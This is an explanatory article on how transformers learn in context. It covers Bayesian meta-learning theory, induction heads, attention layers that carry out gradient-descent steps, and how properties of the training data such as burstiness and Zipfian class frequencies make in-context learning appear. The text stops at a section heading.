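# In-context learning as an algorithm learned in pretraining, and how training data shape and limit it

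## What is in-context learning, and how can training produce it?

In-context learning is a model's ability to get better at a task by using information in its prompt, while the model stays the same. If you give a large language model three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it will usually continue with the French for the fourth. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

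A neural network computes its output by arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. Language models are trained on next-token prediction. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. After training, the weights stay fixed, and an ordinary user can change only the prompt, or context, which consists of the tokens before the prediction.

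Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes every token position through a stack of layers, and attention moves information between positions. An attention head scores the earlier positions for relevance to the current one, then copies in a blend of their contents, weighted by those scores. Heads in higher layers can use the output of lower layers.

The prompt "dax 1, wug 0, dax 1, wug" pairs made-up words with labels. If neither word occurred in training, a model could find the answer, 0, only in the prompt, so a model that gives it has learned in context. In in-weights learning, gradient descent stores the pair in the model's weights instead. This could happen if thousands of training sequences paired "wug" with 0, and the model could then answer 0 to "wug" with no examples before it.

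Once a model has stored the label 0 for "wug" in its weights, a correct answer to the original prompt doesn't show whether the model used the context or its weights. Changing the label in the prompt to 1 separates the two, because a model that relies on the context will output 1 and a model that relies on its weights will output 0. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used similar tests to measure the two abilities in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their test of in-context learning used classes absent from training, with labels assigned afresh in every sequence, and their test of in-weights learning left the queried class out of the context. Outside such tests, the two abilities are harder to separate. In-context learning can draw on stored information, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context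 Learning in Transformers*, and behavior that looks like recall from the weights may involve simple copying from the prompt.

### From designed few-shot learners to GPT-3

Some networks learned from context before GPT-3, but researchers had designed their training to require it. In 2016 Santoro and colleagues trained networks with an external memory on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021), which follows their procedure, describes training episodes that each show 50 or 75 images from 5 or 10 randomly chosen characters. Because the labels changed between episodes, the network could not rely on character-label pairs stored in its weights and had to learn them from the current episode.

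Vinyals and colleagues took the same approach in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016). Each training step sampled a few classes, a small "support set" of labelled examples from them, and a batch of further examples to classify using the support set, so that training had the same form as the eventual test. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights of a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step), and the network's activity came to implement a second learning procedure. This procedure could differ from the original algorithm "in arbitrary ways", but training had configured it to exploit the structure of the training domain.

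GPT-3 learned its 175 billion weights through next-token prediction on a large body of text, without any shuffling of labels. Brown and colleagues then tested it without updating the weights further, typically placing 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. When told that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, it wrote a sensible sentence about a father driving one to work. But even with examples, it did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

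Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from scratch from the examples in its prompt or recognizes a task from training and switches to it. They treated these as the ends of a spectrum and placed different tasks at different points on it. Translation must be learned in pretraining, the initial training on text, while using nonsense words looked more like new learning.

### The two loops

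The common framework for the 2016 networks and for GPT-3 is meta-learning, in which one learning process produces another. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the outer process as a repeated cycle:

1. Reset the network's memory, so that nothing carries over from the previous sequence except through the weights.
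2. Draw a task at random from the training distribution of tasks.
3. Generate one or more sequences of data from that task.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the prediction error on those sequences.

This cycle is the outer loop, and only it changes the weights. The inner loop is what the network does within a single sequence, where later predictions can improve on earlier ones because more of the sequence is available. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner algorithm need not resemble the outer one and may have its own learning rate and update rule, as well as biases that gradient descent lacks. Which algorithm the inner loop uses, and whether it is a form of gradient descent, is a separate question.

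In language modeling, documents take the place of the tasks drawn explicitly in step 2, because each has a subject, a format and a set of names that stay fairly constant within it and differ from those of the next document. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that some kind of in-context learning will arise from any data in which earlier items improve the best possible prediction of later ones. They count working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, following an instruction and learning from labelled examples as kinds of in-context learning. They add that the more general kinds are not guaranteed to arise, since a model that can lower its loss by memorizing may never acquire them. Chan and colleagues traced the outcome partly to statistical properties of the data such as burstiness, the tendency of items to come in clusters.

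### What the outer loop aims at

One can calculate what the outer loop would produce if it worked perfectly. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the derivation in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Write $\tau$ for a task, $p(\tau)$ for its share of the training distribution, and $P(x\mid\tau)$ for the probability that the task generates the sequence $x = x_1,\dots,x_N$. The network, with weights $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(x_n\mid x_{<n})$ to the next item given all the earlier ones. Training minimizes the average loss over tasks and sequences:

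$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid\tau)}\left[-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(x_n\mid x_{<n})\right]$$

The expression in brackets does not contain $\tau$, because the network receives the sequence and never the name of the task. It is therefore legitimate to average over tasks first, which turns the training data into one mixture distribution, $\xi(x)=\int P(x\mid\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau$. The loss then splits in two:

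$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[-\log \xi(x)\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The expectation on the left is the inherent unpredictability of the data, which no choice of weights can alter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities lie from those of the mixture. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. So the best possible network reproduces $\xi$, and its prediction for the next item is

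$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,p(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau,\qquad p(\tau\mid x_{<n})\propto p(\tau)\,P(x_{<n}\mid\tau)$$

Statisticians call this the Bayesian posterior predictive, a weighted average of the predictions implied by each training task. The weights start at the tasks' shares of the training data and shift, as the sequence continues, toward the tasks that fit it best. Minimizing prediction error when the task is hidden produces this averaging without anyone programming in Bayes' rule.

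For example, each task could be a coin with its own fixed probability of heads, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the training tasks. The ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which starts at one half and approaches the coin's true probability. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network of 20 units on such sequences, each ten tosses long, and inspected its memory. The memory states formed a lattice much like the theoretical one, in which each state records the number of heads and tails but not their order.

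The ideal learner depends on the training distribution. Suppose training contained only two coins, equally common, with biases 0.2 and 0.8. After three heads in a row, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from the predictor trained on all biases. After a hundred heads in a row, the predictor trained on all biases gives 0.99, but the two-coin predictor gives only 0.80. More tosses can't raise its prediction above 0.8, because it averages over two coins and neither has a higher probability of heads.

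The derivation identifies the optimal predictor, but real networks may not reach it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) stresses that the result holds for any architecture and so cannot show that a particular one is able to represent or learn the optimum. In small controlled experiments, *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) found that transformers trained on data sampled from a known prior closely approximated the exact posterior predictive. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited capacity, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs as reasons the largest language models may depart from the optimum. Unfamiliar inputs matter most here, because training puts little or no pressure on predictions for sequences that the training tasks rarely or never generate. A network's behavior on those sequences depends on how it generalizes. It could do worse than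 the ideal predictor, or better if the task is outside the training set.

### A mechanism: the induction head

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a network should make, but not how it computes them. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that completes repeated patterns. Given a sequence A B ... A, it raises the probability that B comes next. In the prompt "dax 1, wug 0, dax", A is "dax" and B is its label, 1.

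*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. In the lower layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token before it, so if B follows A, B's position also records that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head in the higher layer attends to the position that records A as the previous token and copies B from there into the prediction. The circuit needs two layers because the previous-token head must store this information before the induction head can search for it. The circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared next to each other in training.

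Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training and scored in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads. When the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the jump too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning by this measure.

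The new behavior also made the models worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" twice.

For large models, the evidence of Olsson and colleagues was only correlational, and later work has narrowed their claim about induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Accuracy on few-shot tasks depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task as a whole. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. Much of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured, since the drop in loss along a text and accuracy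 on few-shot tasks measure different things. Still, many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, so the simpler mechanism may help models learn the more abstract one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe another kind of head, which copies whole words or meanings and matters for tasks such as translation. When the token-copying heads were disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

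Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads form when pairs of adjacent tokens repeat often enough and reliably enough within the training context. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The amount of text per training step predicted when the heads appeared, and model size made no difference.

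### "Trained disposition" and "bounded"

A *trained disposition* is a stable tendency, produced by training, to use context in certain ways. The induction head is a small example, because it makes the model copy what followed last time whether or not copying suits the text. In-context learning is *bounded* if there are tasks the model does not learn however many examples the prompt contains. The ideal two-coin predictor is bounded because it never learns a bias of 0.95, no matter how many tosses it is given.

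Training can produce a disposition without tightly limiting it to the kind of data it was learned from. For example, the induction rule is learned from ordinary text and still works on random tokens. In an extreme case, Ortega and colleagues describe a training distribution made of the outputs of all computer programs. An ideal predictor for it would have every computable pattern among its hypotheses. How limited the disposition is depends on what the training distribution covers and how the network generalizes beyond it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) cautiously states that the guarantees for its own meta-learned predictors extend to deployment insofar as the deployed environment lies within the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of environments to which training gave some probability.

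Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to prompts. Given the right prompt, an ideal predictor can perform near-optimally on any single task that the pretraining distribution covered. A "substantially" novel task, which calls for behavior unlike that of every predictor in the training mixture, may require changing the weights. Predicting a coin whose exact bias never appeared in training is not substantially novel if the training biases were evenly spread. They concede that it is hard to say which tasks are substantially novel for a large language model, because nobody knows the pretraining distribution explicitly.

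The question matters in practice because developers and users keep extending what a trained model can do by putting instructions, documents, worked examples and records of its own earlier attempts in its context. If training shapes how a model uses context, it may also shape which of these gains are possible. Olsson and colleagues raise the related safety concern that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context, so tests on short prompts could miss what the same weights do later.

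## What algorithm does a transformer run on its context?

Like any other learning algorithm, a model that learns in context takes in a set of examples and returns predictions for new inputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that by this standard even ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear function to data, is an in-context learner. Unlike least squares, which statisticians designed, a transformer's procedure is found by gradient descent. To identify it, researchers have trained small transformers on problems with well-understood solutions and compared the transformers with those solutions.

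This work involves three claims that are easy to confuse and that each need separate evidence. The first is that a transformer can express a given algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. The second is that training finds such weights. The third, and most ambitious, is that large language models trained on ordinary text use the algorithm.

### Learning functions from examples

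Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions and no text. A function multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and added the results. For every training prompt, the researchers drew new random coefficients, computed the outputs for a series of random inputs, and trained the model to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. Training used 32 million functions.

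They then tested the transformer on new functions. Twenty examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error from that point on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Recall from training can't explain this, because using the best-fitting of its 32 million training functions for each test would have given an error of about 0.2.

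The same recipe worked for more complicated functions, with a separate transformer for each kind:

| Functions | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, which favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.80 (greedy tree fitting), 0.62 (XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program) |
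| Two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

The transformer beat XGBoost by a large margin on decision trees partly because XGBoost is a general-purpose program, while the transformer had been trained on exactly this family of trees. In these trees, only the sign of each input matters. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs, its error fell to 0.31.

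The linear model also stayed accurate on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, all the example inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the query had another, and the error after 40 examples was only 0.004. But the error rose to 0.58 when the inputs were three times as large as in training, and to 0.30 when they were a third of the size. Least squares would have made no error in either case. So the model had learned something close to least squares for inputs of roughly the size it was trained on, and a much worse method for larger or smaller ones.

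### Which estimator the model matches

Accurate predictions alone are weak evidence of which algorithm a transformer runs, because many methods converge on the same answer given enough clean data. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks closely at prompts with too few examples to determine the function. If a linear function has eight coefficients and the prompt contains five examples, infinitely many linear functions fit perfectly, and algorithms differ in which one they choose. A 16-layer transformer made nearly the same predictions as minimum-norm least squares, which chooses the fitting function with the smallest coefficients. Nearest-neighbor averaging and a single step of gradient descent matched the transformer's predictions much less closely.

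The preference for small coefficients has a Bayesian explanation. The researchers drew the training coefficients from a bell curve centered on zero, so small ones were more probable. When they added random noise to the outputs, the best match became ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. For each combination of noise and coefficient spread, the penalty that matched best was also the optimal one. In this setting, a large enough network came close to the ideal Bayesian predictor.

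On noiseless data, where least squares is the better choice, only models with eight or more layers matched it. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, and a one-layer model was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. The algorithm a transformer runs therefore depends on how much computation the network can do as well as on its training data.

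Akyürek and colleagues also looked for the calculation inside the network using probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from a model's internal activity. Probes could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output, by about layer 7, and the final coefficients by about layer 12. This order is consistent with both gradient descent and ridge regression, which need that sum early on. However, a probe can show only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

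### One attention layer as one gradient step

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement a step of gradient descent with several layers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this with a single attention layer.

Take a linear model that predicts $Wx$ for input $x$, starts with weights $W_0$, and has the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$ on the examples in the prompt. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes its weights by

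$$\Delta W=-\alpha\sum_i (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

and so changes its prediction for the query $x_q$ by

$$\Delta W\,x_q=-\alpha\sum_i (W_0x_i-y_i)\,(x_i^{\top}x_q)$$

In this sum, each example contributes its current error multiplied by a number that measures how well its input lines up with the query. An attention head computes a weighted sum of the same form, except that a softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention without the softmax is called *linear attention*.

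In the construction, each example is one token with two parts, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the query token is $(x_q,-W_0x_q)$. The layer's weights make it do the following:

1. Score each example against the current token by the product of their inputs, $x_i^{\top}x_j$.
2. Take the error $W_0x_i-y_i$ as the content to copy from example $i$.
3. Add up the contents weighted by the scores, multiply by $\alpha$, and add the result to the second part of the current token.

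Every target $y_j$ then becomes $y_j-\Delta W x_j$. Changing the targets while keeping $W_0$ fixed gives the same errors as updating the weights to $W_0+\Delta W$, because $(W_0+\Delta W)x-y$ equals $W_0x-(y-\Delta W x)$. The second part of the query token becomes $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$, and multiplying it by −1 gives the updated prediction.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The rule is doubling, so the answer is 6. Ordinary gradient descent starts here with a weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10, so the weight rises to 1 and the prediction is 3. At the new weight the slope is −5, so the weight rises to 1.5 and the prediction is 4.5.

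The attention layer gets the same numbers without changing any weight. It scores the two examples 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and their contents are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is −30, which the step size reduces to −3, and reversing the sign gives 3. Meanwhile the layer has updated the examples themselves, and a further layer with the same weights continues from there:

| | Examples | Second part of the query token | Prediction |
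|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1), (2, 2) | −3 | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5), (2, 1) | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After three layers | (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) | −5.25 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining distance to 6. In this version, the query token supplies no scores or contents for other tokens to use.

### Whether training finds these weights

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions, with ten examples per prompt. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient descent step at the best step size. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after rescaling, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Training had tuned the step size to inputs between −1 and 1, and on larger inputs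 the trained layer and gradient descent both got worse by the same amount.

This is strong evidence about a very simple network. The researchers suspect that one gradient step is the best such a small layer can do. If so, a successfully trained layer would almost certainly learn to do that.

The match is looser for deeper networks. Trained models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant, GD++, to describe these models. It also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. GD++ fitted a five-layer model almost perfectly, but only after they tuned ten numbers, two for each layer. Averaging the weights no longer preserved the loss.

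With the softmax restored, a single layer could not match a gradient step on these tasks, though two heads together could approximate it. When inputs and outputs were separate tokens, as words are in text, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer seemed to be used for joining each input to its output, much as the first half of an induction head does.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, kept the softmax and changed the task to classification. Each prompt contained labelled points on a sphere, and a point's class depended on which of several hidden class centers was closest. They proved that one softmax layer can express a step of *kernel* gradient descent, which replaces the plain product of two inputs with a measure of similarity and can therefore learn curved boundaries. If $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the class of example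 $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the predicted class probabilities are

$$\hat y_q=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(a\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\,b\,x_i^{\top}x_q}}{\sum_i e^{\,b\,x_i^{\top}x_q}}\right)$$

where training sets the constants $a$ and $b$. The denominator acts as a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query. The proof assumes that all inputs have length 1 and that the implicit model starts from zero. One-layer models that they trained on the task behaved much as the theory predicts.

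This formula can also be described as a vote, in which each example counts toward its own label and nearby examples count for more. Statisticians call this method kernel smoothing and describe it without gradients. The first step of the doubling example fits this description too, since the prediction, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), is a weighted sum of the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent for a single layer that starts from zero. They differ at the second step, which works on the errors left over from the first. The evidence for gradient descent in particular therefore has to come from the deeper models, where the match is less exact.

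Other tasks lead to other algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on one of the few tokens before it. A table gives the probability that one token leads to another. This table is the same for every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. But sequences differ in how often the next token depends on each earlier position, so the model has to infer these proportions from context.

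The three-layer construction starts by treating all positions as equally likely. If the table gives the current token a probability of 0.6 after the previous token and 0.2 after the one before that, the two positions receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit. The network combines this credit over the sequence, and a softmax turns the result into estimated proportions. This computation is exactly one step of mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent suited to quantities that must be positive and add up to 1. The estimate approximates the ideal Bayesian one, which has no simple formula.

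The proof assumes a simplified transformer made only of attention layers, with the correct table already in its weights. Models that D'Angelo and Flammarion trained from scratch made similar predictions and developed similar attention patterns. The construction can infer new proportions from context but not a new table, so it would assign the credit wrongly on a sequence generated from a different table.

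### Whether language models work this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these findings don't automatically carry over to language models. Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues trained their models directly on prompts made of input-output pairs and tested them on the same family of tasks, whereas language models learn from text without that fixed structure. These experiments therefore don't show that training on text produces gradient descent, even if training that rewards little else can do so.

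They also argue that the hand-built weights look nothing like real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, von Oswald's construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection isn't decisive, because the construction fixes only certain products of matrices, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

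A more serious problem is that the right step size depends on the number of examples, which a fixed weight cannot adjust to. If the prompt in the doubling example listed each pair five times, the same layers would predict 15 and then −7.5, moving further from 6 at each step.

Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B itself. They either put up to eight labelled examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model's weights on the examples by gradient descent and tested it without them in the prompt. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

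A language model's answers also change with the order of its examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024) reply in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that this difference is easy to remove by running gradient descent on one example at a time. That answers the objection in principle, but Shen and colleagues had also measured this version of gradient descent, and in-context learning was still considerably more sensitive to order.

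Deutch and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues, which reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal activity in much the same way as fine-tuning on them. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and added a control that the original lacked, the same network with random weights. An untrained network can't learn from context, so any similarity it shows must have another source.

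One measure compared the directions in which the two methods shift the attention layers' output, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets, and the untrained one scored as high or higher on four of them. An earlier version of this measure could give two random changes a score of 0.25. On another measure, based on where the model attends, the trained model scored clearly higher than the untrained one on some datasets and about the same on others.

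They also give a structural reason to doubt the match between in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers above it. A version of gradient descent without that dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, but the similarity scores remained low.

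These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the language model. They are less informative about von Oswald's proposal, in which the gradient steps apply to a small linear model represented in the network's activity. Shen and colleagues also tried to test this proposal by fine-tuning one matrix in a single middle or deep layer, but they could not search every part of the network where such a model might be. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

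Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general connection between context and weights. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer usually passes to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone and $A(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. Removing the context and changing $W$ by

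$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^{2}}$$

leaves the result exactly the same. If $W$ is 2, and the context raises the attention output from 1 to 3, then $\Delta W$ is 4, and 6 × 1 equals 2 × 3. The change is *low-rank*: it is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, a single column multiplied by a single row. The proof requires only that $A(x)$ is not zero, and a longer version covers full stacks of layers.

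The theorem holds for every prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it applies to real language models but can't show that they have learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, and note that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be rewritten this way. Their evidence that the changes resemble useful learning comes from transformers trained on linear regression, where the implicit updates aligned closely with those from fine-tuning.

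The change in $W$ also depends on the query, even when the examples stay the same. To get around this, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single change to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer model. As the number of queries grew, the changed model's answers to new queries without the examples came close to the original model's answers with the full prompt.

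## Which properties of training data make in-context learning appear?

Each regression prompt used by Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues came from a new function, so a network had to learn in context. With ordinary text, a model can also lower its loss a great deal by storing facts and word meanings in its weights, because most words mean much the same from one document to the next. Chan and colleagues therefore built training data that a network could fit in either way, and varied the statistics of the data to find out when in-context learning would appear.

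### Training data with two solutions

The images came from Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters that Santoro and colleagues had used in 2016. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, unlike in the 2016 experiments, so a network could memorize the labels, as an ordinary image classifier does.

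In a *bursty* sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight context images, so the network could find the answer by looking for a matching image and copying the label after it. A second character, the distractor, also appeared three times, so that answering with the most common label would not work. In non-bursty sequences, all the images were drawn at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appears in only about one in 200 of these contexts, so the context almost never helps.

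Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 weights, together with an image encoder that turned each picture into a list of numbers. They gave it two tests:

- For in-context learning, the context showed four examples each of two unseen characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. The researchers compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing would score 1/2.
- For in-weights learning, with the query's character missing from the context, the network had to choose among all the training labels, so guessing would usually score 1/1,600.

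Both solutions are correct on a bursty training sequence, so Chan and colleagues call a network's reliance on one or the other a bias. They also ran the in-context test on characters from training, with new labels. The networks scored only slightly higher than on unseen characters, which is good evidence that they were not just retrieving familiar examples.

### Making memorization harder or the context more useful

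In Chan and colleagues' experiment, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse as the share of bursty sequences rose. With no bursty sequences, the context contains almost nothing to learn from. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with 13 network designs, and none learned in context without bursty sequences. In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, in-context learning appeared early and then weakened with further training.

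When Chan and colleagues held the bursty share at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning again improved at the expense of in-weights learning. A network that memorizes then has 16 times as many labels to store, and each character appears a sixteenth as often, while the copying rule stays the same. Fewer exposures don't explain the whole effect, because the network with 1,600 characters was much slower to memorize even after equal exposure to each character.

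The researchers rotated and mirrored Omniglot's images to get more classes than the dataset contains. Training on the resulting 12,800 classes strengthened in-context learning further. The larger number of classes may not explain all of this gain, because some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so the same image could have several labels.

They also tested that cause directly by giving each character several possible labels. Each sequence used one randomly chosen label per character throughout. The more labels a character had, the more the network learned in context. If a character has four equally likely labels, a network that relies only on its weights can be right only a quarter of the time, but a bursty context shows which label is in use. Similarly, a word with several senses, such as "bank", usually keeps one meaning within a document.

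Another experiment changed how much the images within each class varied. In the easiest version every character had a single image, in others the researchers added random noise to that image, and in the hardest they used all 20 drawings by different people. More variation generally led to more in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, because variation also makes it harder to match the query to the context, but it apparently hampered memorization more. The full set of drawings was difficult enough to limit both in-context learning and memorization.

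### Why a skewed distribution allowed both

In these experiments all classes were equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Large language models clearly have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the reason was the uneven frequency of words, which roughly follows a Zipfian distribution. If $r$ is a class's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability is

$$p(r)\propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

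where the exponent $\alpha$ sets the skew. With 12,800 classes and an exponent of 0, the ten most common classes make up less than 0.1% of the data. Their share is 29% at an exponent of 1 and 94% at an exponent of 2.

At an exponent of 0, the network learned in context and memorized nothing. Raising the exponent skewed the data toward common classes, which reduced in-context learning and improved memory for the ten most common classes. At an exponent of 1, both abilities were strong in the same network. It saw common classes often enough to store their labels, while thousands of rare classes still made up most of the data, so copying from the context remained useful. At higher exponents, the rare classes almost disappeared from training, and so did in-context learning. The network did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent.

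Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ in other training setups. The coexistence was also less complete than it appeared in the main test. When the network could choose among all labels instead of only 0 and 1, its in-context score at an exponent of 1 fell but stayed well above chance. The network could choose correctly between the two labels in the context, but when all labels were allowed, it often gave one that wasn't in the context.

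### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of roughly the same size. They used 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences, and tried 60 combinations of network and training settings. None of the recurrent networks scored above chance on the in-context test. They also memorized no better than the transformers, so their failure was not a trade-off for better memorization. The researchers concluded that in-context learning needs both the right data and the right architecture.

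Later work supports a weaker claim about architecture. Lee and colleagues ran the image task about 1,500 times. All three of their recurrent designs learned in context in their best runs but failed on average, and the researchers attribute the successes to lucky training settings. RetNet, a newer alternative to the transformer, succeeded in only 2 of 108 runs. Chan and colleagues had tried 15 settings per network, so they could easily have missed such rare successes.

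Lee and colleagues also gave the 13 designs tasks that only the context could solve, such as recalling arbitrary pairs, and all of them learned to do so. So recurrent networks can learn in context, but they rarely learn to when memorizing also works. Transformers also differ from one another. When half the sequences were bursty, a Llama 2-style transformer strongly favored the context and a GPT-2-style one did not, possibly because they encode positions differently.

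Other studies agree that in-context learning doesn't require attention. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks trained on linear regression prompts can learn the same solution as linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues matched to a gradient step. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that multilayer perceptrons, which have neither attention nor recurrence, did about as well as transformers on synthetic tasks given the same amount of compute. They leave open whether this holds for large models on real tasks.

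### A race between two solutions

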